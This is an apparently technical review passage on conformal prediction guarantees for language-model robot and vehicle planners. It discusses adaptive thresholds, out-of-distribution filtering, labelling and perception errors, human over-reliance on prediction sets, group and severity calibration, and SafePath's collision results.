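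When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start with a threshold from one fixed environment, it often violated the safety limits. With the robust thresholds, coverage stayed at the 90% target and safety was nearly perfect in all ten test environments. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions when the fixed-environment threshold had lost its coverage, so a loss of coverage doesn't always lead to an accident.

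Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a similar correction for the car and the pedestrian. Before the car changes its plan, the planner enlarges the region by the most that the change could affect the pedestrian:

new radius = calibrated radius + β_T × (largest change in the car's controls)

The constant β_T limits how far the pedestrian's path can move for a given change in the car's controls. With this correction, the region shrank from round to round and coverage stayed at the target. The planner needs a valid value for β_T and a first plan known to be safe.

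Neither method transfers easily to a language planner. Sideways speed is a single number that the vehicle can measure, but there is no obvious equivalent for how people in a household phrase their requests. A small change in steering also has a limited effect on a pedestrian, whereas changing one word of a robot's plan may lead it to put a different bowl in the microwave.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

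A robot that finds out whether its prediction sets were right can adjust its threshold as it goes along. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule for this in 2021. The robot uses a working failure rate εₜ for request t and updates it afterwards:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct option and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustments. With ε = 15% and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the working rate by 1.7 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises the rate by 0.3 points.

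The rule needs no assumption about how conditions change. The working rate can't drift far below 0, because the robot then keeps every option and can't miss, or far above 1, because it then keeps none and always misses. Adding up the updates over T requests therefore gives

|share of misses − ε| ≤ (max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ) / (γT)

For the values above and a starting rate of 15%, the share of misses is within 4.4 percentage points of the target after 1,000 requests and within half a point after 10,000. A household robot with 20 requests a day would take 50 days to reach 1,000 requests.

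This guarantee applies to the long-run average, so a robot could fail repeatedly after a move to a new home and still reach the target average by asking about everything later. Rahaman et al. and Mirzaeedodangeh et al. both object to the rule because later caution does not undo an earlier collision.

A robot that asks for help has a more basic problem with feedback. The person's answer shows whether the correct option was in the set, but the robot may get no feedback when it acts on a singleton, and wrong singletons are the most harmful misses. Suppose all of a robot's misses are wrong singletons, nobody reports them, and the robot counts silence as success. Its working failure rate then rises by 0.3 percentage points with every request, doubling from 15% to 30% after 50 requests, and the robot becomes more likely to act without asking.

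Michelle Zhao and colleagues' 2024 work on conformalized interactive imitation learning covers robots that learn from a person who gives feedback only some of the time. If feedback arrives with a known probability p, the robot can wait for feedback before updating and use a step of γ/p instead of γ, which keeps the average adjustment the same as with constant feedback. This fails if p is zero, as it is for unassisted actions that nobody ever checks.

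A robot could avoid this problem by asking about a random 5% of its singletons. Each of those checks would adjust the working rate by 20 times as much, so with γ = 0.02 a single miss would lower it by 34 percentage points. Avoiding such jumps would require a much smaller γ, which would make the robot adapt more slowly.

### Filtering out unfamiliar instructions

The last remedy is to recognise unfamiliar instructions and not rely on the guarantee for them. In SCP-NL2TL, Wang and colleagues place a filter in front of the translator. A program converts each instruction x into a vector and computes D(x), its average distance to the nearest instructions in a reference set. It compares D(x) with the distances of m other familiar instructions:

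p(x) = (1 + number of the m instructions with a distance of at least D(x)) / (m + 1)

If p(x) is below a chosen level δ, the program defers the instruction, meaning it doesn't attempt a translation. With m = 50 and δ = 5%, it defers an instruction if at most one of the 50 is as far from the reference set as that instruction is. By the same ranking argument as for coverage, it defers a familiar instruction with probability at most 2/51, or 3.9%.

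The theorem limits only these false alarms. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar instructions, and no method can guarantee catching them all. But the filter can't increase the joint risk, because it only removes translations the program might otherwise have accepted.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on signal temporal logic with a risk budget of 10%. They chose the acceptance threshold and the filter's reference set using one difficulty tier, then tested on each tier without recalibrating. The table identifies each tier by its number of atomic propositions.

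| Calibrated on | Tested on | Joint risk without filter | Joint risk with filter | Instructions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Up to 2 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| Up to 2 | 3 | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Up to 2 | 4 or more | 8.3% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| 3 | Up to 2 | 10.9% | 2.6% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 12.5% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 4 or more | 12.3% | 7.6% | 25.3% |
| 4 or more | Up to 2 | 10.9% | 2.6% | 32.1% |
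| 4 or more | 3 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 2.6% |
| 4 or more | 4 or more | 13.7% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

The paper's text doesn't match these figures. Wang and colleagues write that all six shifts raised the joint risk, to between 10.9% and 15.1%, but the table has two at 6.4% and 8.3%. Only three of the six are higher than the unshifted result, whether we compare results for the same calibration tier or the same test tier. They also write that the filter brought four shifted settings back below the budget, but in the table it brought back only three of the four that had been above it.

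Two of the unshifted results also exceed the budget, at 12.5% and 13.7% without the filter and 11.0% and 13.7% with it. Because the guarantee is marginal, an unlucky threshold could explain the excess. If so, some of the risk in the shifted rows may not come from the shift.

The filter nevertheless lowered the risk in five of the six shifted settings. In four of them, it deferred between 5.2% and 15.6% of instructions that the acceptance threshold would have let through, and 39% to 72% of those translations were wrong. It deferred a larger share of the simplest instructions, 32.1% or 39.5%, when the reference set came from a harder tier, although many of the deferred translations were correct.

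The filter had no effect in the highest-risk setting, where a program calibrated on the hardest tier received instructions with three propositions. These instructions looked familiar, so the filter deferred only 2.6% of them, and the acceptance threshold would have withheld all of those anyway. The test was also fairly mild, because all three tiers come from the same dataset. Instructions about sensor data or happy animations would probably be easier to distinguish from delivery tasks, but nobody has reported trying this filter with ConformalNL2LTL.

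A filter that checks only instructions can't detect a new temperature setting or a compressed model. Developers can catch these changes by recording the model, settings, prompt, sample count and skill list at calibration and blocking the program from running if any of them differs. If a new user interprets "while" differently, the change is harder to catch because it doesn't appear in the instruction or the settings, and it may become apparent only when the user sees the robot doing the wrong thing.

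## Why a correct plan in the set does not make the robot safe

KnowNo and the systems built on it guarantee how often the prediction set contains the option that a labeller marked as correct. For that to mean that nobody gets hurt, the marked option has to be harmless, the robot has to see the scene correctly, the person has to answer its questions correctly, and its movements have to succeed. By Boole's inequality,

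P(something goes wrong) ≤ P(harmful label) + P(false scene description) + P(label missing from the set) + P(wrong answer from a person) + P(failed movement)

Calibration bounds the third term by ε but does not bound the other four. A change in conditions after calibration can raise any of the five.

### What the label means

Suppose a person tells a robot to leave a pan of oil on a lit hob and tidy the bedroom. If the labeller marked that plan as correct, carrying it out counts as a success even if it starts a fire.

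Labellers can take safety into account, for example by marking the metal bowl as wrong even though the instruction allows it. Developers could also add "decline the request" to every list and mark it as correct for dangerous requests, so that obeying such a request would count as a failure. Both methods work only for dangers that the labeller notices.

Mistakes in labels are harder to spot when the label is a formula. In the naming rules of Sundarsingh and colleagues, crate_8 is true if the robot is near crate 8, and p_crate_8 is true if it has picked the crate up. Yet they print the translation of "Never pick up crate 8" as

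□¬crate_8

By the paper's own rules, this means that the robot must never be near the crate. The right formula is □¬p_crate_8. The error may only be a misprint in the paper. If the dataset contains the same error, a translator that wrote the right formula would be marked wrong, and the guarantee would apply to the wrong one.

This mistake is cautious, because a robot that never goes near the crate can't pick it up. At worst the mission becomes impossible, for example if the robot starts next to the crate. The reverse mistake would be dangerous. If the crate held something toxic and the label for "never go near crate 8" was □¬p_crate_8, the robot could drive up to it and still satisfy the formula labelled correct. A second labeller might catch such errors, and so might ARTEMIS's method of asking people to accept or reject example behaviours.

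### What the robot sees

The planner's description of the scene comes from an object detector or, in some experiments, from a program that knows the true scene. Ren and colleagues count reliance on this description as part of their main limitation, because the guarantee assumes that the text fully describes the relevant objects. If the detector calls a metal bowl plastic, the model can be rightly confident, given that text, in "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and a labeller who reads the same text will agree.

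The best remedy is to label against the real scene. The developers would run the camera and detector in every calibration scenario, and the labeller would look at the actual counter. If the text left out the right action, the labeller would mark option E, "an option not listed here". The nonconformity scores would then reflect the detector's errors, and the guarantee would cover perception and planning together.

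Including the detector's errors in calibration could make the robot ask many more questions. Suppose the detector misdescribes a bowl in 6% of scenarios and the model is confident every time. With a 5% target, the cut-off would have to fall to the tiny scores that option E gets in those scenarios. The developers would also need to calibrate on real scenes instead of written ones, and recalibrate whenever they changed the detector.

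Alternatively, perception can have its own conformal guarantee. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, tested their learned scores on object detection. A detector with such a guarantee might output "a bowl, plastic or metal", and the planner would have to allow for both. The failure rates add up, so if the detector misses in at most 3% of scenarios and the planner in at most 5%, the combined guarantee is only that neither misses in at least 92% of scenarios.

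### What the robot does

In the kitchen tests, Ren and colleagues recorded how often the robot chose an acceptable plan and how often it completed the task. The last column divides the second rate by the first.

| Method | Plan success | Task success | Tasks completed when the plan was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 87% |
| Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 86% |
| No Help | 62% | 51% | 82% |

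KnowNo's plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed fewer than 85% of its tasks. To complete 85% with the same motor skills, it would need correct plans about 97% of the time. It could not complete 90% of tasks even with perfect plans.

Ren and colleagues suggest including uncertainty in the robot's movements in the calibration. That would give the user an accurate figure, but it wouldn't raise the completion rate much. A lower cut-off only makes the robot ask more questions, which doesn't prevent physical failures such as dropping an object.

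A dropped can of Coke is usually harmless, but hitting a person is not. Conformal prediction can address collisions directly, by working on positions instead of options. Rahaman and colleagues describe the method for a vehicle that predicts where the agents around it will go. Each calibration run gets one score:

score = largest value of (distance between predicted and actual position) / σ

The maximum is over all agents, all times at which the vehicle makes a prediction, and all the future times it predicts. The constant σ is larger for predictions further ahead. If C is the calibrated threshold, then with probability at least 1 − ε, every agent stays within C × σ of its predicted position at every predicted time. The controller plans a path that keeps a safety margin from all these regions.

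In a made-up example, C is 1.5, the safety margin is 0.5 metres, and σ is 0.2 metres for predictions one second ahead and 0.5 metres for predictions three seconds ahead. The robot would stay 0.8 metres from where it expects a person to be in one second, and 1.25 metres from where it expects them to be in three.

This protects people from collisions even if the language model has misread the instruction. The protection still depends on people moving as they did in the calibration runs, the robot following its planned path, and the controller always being able to find a path outside the regions. It also only keeps the robot at a distance from people, so it would not stop the robot from carrying the metal bowl to the microwave.

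### How well people choose from a set

The proofs assume that people answer correctly, and Ren and colleagues assumed this in their experiments too. Text and image labelling tasks provide better evidence about people's choices.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photos, emotions in Reddit comments or types of name in Wikipedia sentences. Some worked without help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the top three answers.

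But on the Reddit comments, people with prediction sets gave the right answer 59.1% of the time, although the sets contained it 91.8% of the time. In about a third of cases, the right answer was in the set and the person chose a different one. The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people with prediction sets did worse than the model alone. Their accuracy was highest when the set had one answer and fell as the sets grew, so a robot that acts without asking when the set has one answer asks people only about the harder cases.

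These participants had to guess which emotion other people had assigned to a comment. A robot's user often has an advantage over them, because someone who wants the Coke in the top drawer knows which drawer they mean. The advantage is smaller if the answer depends on facts, such as whether a bowl is safe to heat, or if a remote operator answers for the user. It may disappear if the options are pieces of a temporal logic formula.

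People may also trust the set too much. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people labeled images with the help of different displays. Prediction sets led to lower accuracy than lists of the model's top predictions on ordinary images, but were more helpful on images distorted by effects such as blur or frost. Participants tended to over-rely on the model's predictions even when its confidence was poorly calibrated.

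Over-reliance on the set matters most when every option in it is wrong. The person should then stop the robot, but someone who trusts the set may pick one of the options. Stopping and picking a wrong option both count as failures in the proof, so human error can make a robot more dangerous without lowering its success rate.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set does not show which of its members are more credible. It might help if the robot showed its confidence in each option, together with a prominent "none of these". But confidence scores could also pass the model's biases on to the person. In the photo task, for several kinds of object that the model recognised badly, people who saw its prediction sets did worse than people who worked alone.

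### Failures that gather in the dangerous tasks

Even if every other link holds, a 95% success rate weights all failures equally and doesn't limit where they occur. Suppose a robot does 1,000 tasks, 100 of which are risky because they involve heat, blades or medicines. At a 95% success rate, it would fail about 50 tasks, and all of those failures could be among the risky ones.

| | Failures in 900 ordinary tasks | Failures in 100 risky tasks | Success overall | Success in risky tasks |
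|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures spread evenly | 45 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| All failures in risky tasks | 0 | 50 | 95% | 50% |

If a failure in a risky task does 100 times as much harm as one in an ordinary task, the total harm in the second row is about nine times that in the first (5,000 units against 545).

Calibration can produce the second row even when the developers make no mistakes. Suppose they label 400 scenarios, 40 of them risky, and set a 5% target. The threshold is the 381st smallest score, which leaves 19 scenarios above it. If the risky tasks are unusual, and the model is least confident in the correct option on unusual tasks, all 19 may be risky. The prediction set would then omit the correct option in about half of the risky tasks.

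This is almost the worst that the guarantee allows. For a group that makes up a share δ of all scenarios,

coverage in the group ≥ 1 − ε/δ

With ε = 5% and δ = 10%, the limit is 50%. It is zero for a group that makes up 5% of scenarios or less. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of all patients but never for those under 25.

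Coverage is often more even than this in practice. Zhang and colleagues used a score designed to adapt to difficult images, and with a target of 95%, their coverage stayed between 94.6% and 97.8% in every range of set sizes they list. But the overall guarantee doesn't imply even coverage, and set size doesn't measure danger.

### Why no method can promise 95% for every scenario

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each context x separately:

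P(correct option in the set | x) ≥ 1 − ε for every x

Vladimir Vovk in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about the distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the theorem in a form that also applies to lists of options. If a method has this kind of coverage under every possible distribution, then whenever no single context has a positive probability, it must include each option, right or wrong, with probability at least 1 − ε. With five options and ε = 5%, the average set would contain at least 4.75 of them, and the robot would ask about nearly everything.

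Calibration data can't rule out exceptions in a small enough group of contexts. For any context x and wrong option y, we can imagine a second world that is the same except that y is correct in contexts almost identical to x. If these contexts are rare enough, the calibration set will almost certainly contain none of them, so the data will look the same in both worlds. A method that guarantees 1 − ε coverage in every context must include y with probability at least 1 − ε in the second world. Since the data don't distinguish the two worlds, it must do the same in the first, where y is wrong.

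Strictly speaking, a text prompt does have a positive probability, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. If that probability is p and there are N calibration scenarios, the same argument shows that each option must be in the prompt's set with probability at least 1 − ε − Np. For a prompt that comes up once in a million requests and a calibration set of 400, the Np term lowers the bound by only 0.04 percentage points.

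The result has held for over a decade. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same limit by rewriting coverage for each context as marginal coverage over another family of distributions.

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of scenarios. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% coverage overall, which takes at least 199 calibration scenarios. Then even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the groups can be arbitrary. Developers who want smaller prediction sets have to specify in advance which groups they care about.

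### Calibrating by group and by severity

The simplest approach is to sort the calibration scenarios into groups and compute a threshold for each. Coverage is then at least 1 − ε within every group. With the example's 40 risky scenarios and a 5% target, the threshold for risky tasks would be the 39th smallest of their scores, leaving one scenario above it instead of 19. The robot would ask for help with risky tasks much more often, but could behave much the same in ordinary ones.

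Developers can also choose a stricter target for the risky group. For a 1% failure rate, they need at least 99 risky scenarios. If a tenth of requests are risky, finding that many would take about 1,000 random requests, but developers can collect risky requests separately, as long as they resemble the ones the robot will get.

The robot has to recognise which group a task belongs to before it acts. It might do this by looking for words such as "oven" or "knife", or for such objects in the scene. If the robot misses a hazard, for example because its detector labels a metal bowl as plastic, the task will get the more relaxed threshold. Each group's guarantee is still an average, so failures can be concentrated in the worst tenth of the risky tasks.

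Other methods vary the threshold more smoothly. Barber and colleagues consider groups of similar cases, such as patients who resemble the one a doctor is seeing. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes related work that uses quantile regression to get approximately the right coverage for each kind of case.

Instead of grouping scenarios, developers can weight failures by the harm they do. Conformal risk control, which SCP-NL2TL uses to limit accepted errors, works for any bounded loss that can only fall as the sets grow. Let each miss cost between 0 and 1 according to its severity, say 1 in a risky task and 0.01 in an ordinary one. With 400 calibration scenarios, the rule is

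(total severity of the misses + 1) / 401 ≤ harm budget

A budget of 0.6% limits the total severity to 1.4, which allows one miss in a risky scenario and 40 in ordinary ones. The threshold that left 19 risky scenarios uncovered would have a corrected average harm of 5%, so the rule would reject it.

The severity must depend on the scenario and not on what the robot does, because real harm doesn't always fall as the sets grow. If the set is empty, the robot asks for help and does no damage. A slightly lower cut-off may let in a single wrong option, which the robot then carries out. Developers can keep the proof valid by treating every miss as if the robot had done the worst thing it could do in that scenario. This makes the robot more cautious than necessary, and somebody still has to foresee the worst outcome and assign it a numerical severity.

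### Repeated use

A failure rate per task can sound low and still make a failure likely over a week. If each task succeeds with probability 99% and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tasks is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A household robot that handles 20 requests a day would reach 100 tasks in five days. If it had a 95% chance of success on each task, the chance of at least one failure in that time would be 99.4%.

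Calibrating each task at 0.01% is enough to keep the chance of any failure over 100 tasks to 1%. This takes at least 9,999 labelled scenarios, or about 37 hours of work at the speed that Ren and colleagues report for single-step tasks. That much labelling is feasible, but the worst scenario would then set the cut-off, so the robot would probably ask about everything.

Failures in one household are unlikely to be independent. For example, KnowNo's bias towards the top drawer would cause the same mistake each time someone in the household meant the middle one. If failures cluster like this, more households will have none, but the affected ones will have many. A person who sees the same mistake twice can at least learn to word the request differently.

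Safety depends on how many failures do harm. If one failure in 1,000 is harmful, the chance of harm in 100 tasks at a 99% success rate is about 0.1%. The coverage guarantee does not measure or limit this fraction, so developers have to do so in some other way.

### SafePath and the source of its safety

One system does claim a guarantee of safety. Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea (2025), in *SafePath*, apply conformal prediction to a language model that plans a car's path over the next three seconds. It works in three stages:

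1. A language model reads a description of the traffic and proposes several paths, each with six waypoints.
2. A second model scores the paths as lettered options, and the system keeps those above the calibrated cut-off.
3. If one path remains, the car takes it. If several remain and are all similar, it takes the one with the fewest predicted collisions. If they differ, or if none remains, a human takes over.

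They define a safe path as one that avoids collisions, obeys traffic rules and keeps a safe distance from others. Their theorem guarantees that the final path is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It treats every path in the driving data as safe, so a path counts as safe if it matches what a human driver did. It also assumes that a human who takes over acts safely and that similar paths are equally safe. The system measures similarity by comparing the paths' text, which may be almost identical for two paths half a metre apart, even if only one of them hits a cyclist. The list also has no "none of these" option, so the guarantee fails if the first model proposes no safe path. Doula and colleagues added the recorded path to the list when they tested coverage.

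Even then, coverage was below the target at all five levels tested, including 87% for a target of 90% and 37% for a target of 50%. Chance is unlikely to explain these shortfalls, because the calibration set had 5,000 samples.

SafePath nevertheless had few collisions. On recorded city traffic, its average collision rate was 0.13%, compared with 0.44% for GPT-Driver, an earlier language-model planner. In simulated traffic that reacted to the car, SafePath succeeded 98% of the time and GPT-Driver 73%. The car never handed control to a human in these comparisons, because Doula and colleagues chose a similarity requirement so low that every set counted as similar.

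The appendix suggests where the improvement came from. It compares several ways of choosing among the paths that remained after the conformal step:

| How the car chose | Collisions, ε = 30% | Collisions, ε = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest model confidence | 0.47% | 0.41% |
| At random | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| Average of the paths | 0.28% | 0.23% |
| Fewest predicted collisions | 0.20% | 0.13% |

Taking the path the model was most confident in led to more collisions than choosing a path at random. Checking each path for predicted collisions cut the collision rate to about half that of random choice, or less. With that check, the car had fewer collisions at the lower-coverage setting, so coverage was a poor guide to safety here.

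Doula and colleagues credit conformal prediction with reducing the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.13%, but it is unclear how much the conformal step contributed. The figures they list for the system without conformal prediction are identical, at every time horizon, to the appendix figures for the complete system with ε = 30%. The 0.13% matches the rate for the complete system with ε = 50%. The comparison may therefore show only the effect of changing ε.

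### Rules that the robot checks before it acts

SafePath's collision check is a simple case of a safety constraint that doesn't depend on the language model's confidence. Developers can write other constraints in advance and have a conventional program enforce them whatever the prediction set contains. For a robot that plans from a formula φ, they can add a fixed rule to every mission:

φ ∧ □¬(metal_inside ∧ microwave_on)

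Here metal_inside is true if there is metal in the microwave. If the translator misreads the instruction and writes a formula that requires heating the metal bowl, no plan can satisfy the combined formula, and a sound planner will report that the mission is impossible. For a robot that chooses actions from a list, the program can check each action against the rules just before the robot carries it out, including actions a person picked.

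Such a rule needs no calibration data and applies to every task, not just a chosen share of them. It also makes the robot refuse a harmful request that a labeller marked as correct. That refusal counts as a failure under the coverage guarantee, so a safer robot can have a lower success rate.

The rule has weaknesses that calibration does not. It covers only hazards that somebody thought of, and a list long enough to cover a whole household may block many harmless actions. It also depends on the robot's sensors, because metal_inside stays false if the detector classifies the metal bowl as plastic. The robot also needs something safe to do when a rule blocks its plan. Standing still is usually safe, but not if there is a pan of oil on the hob.
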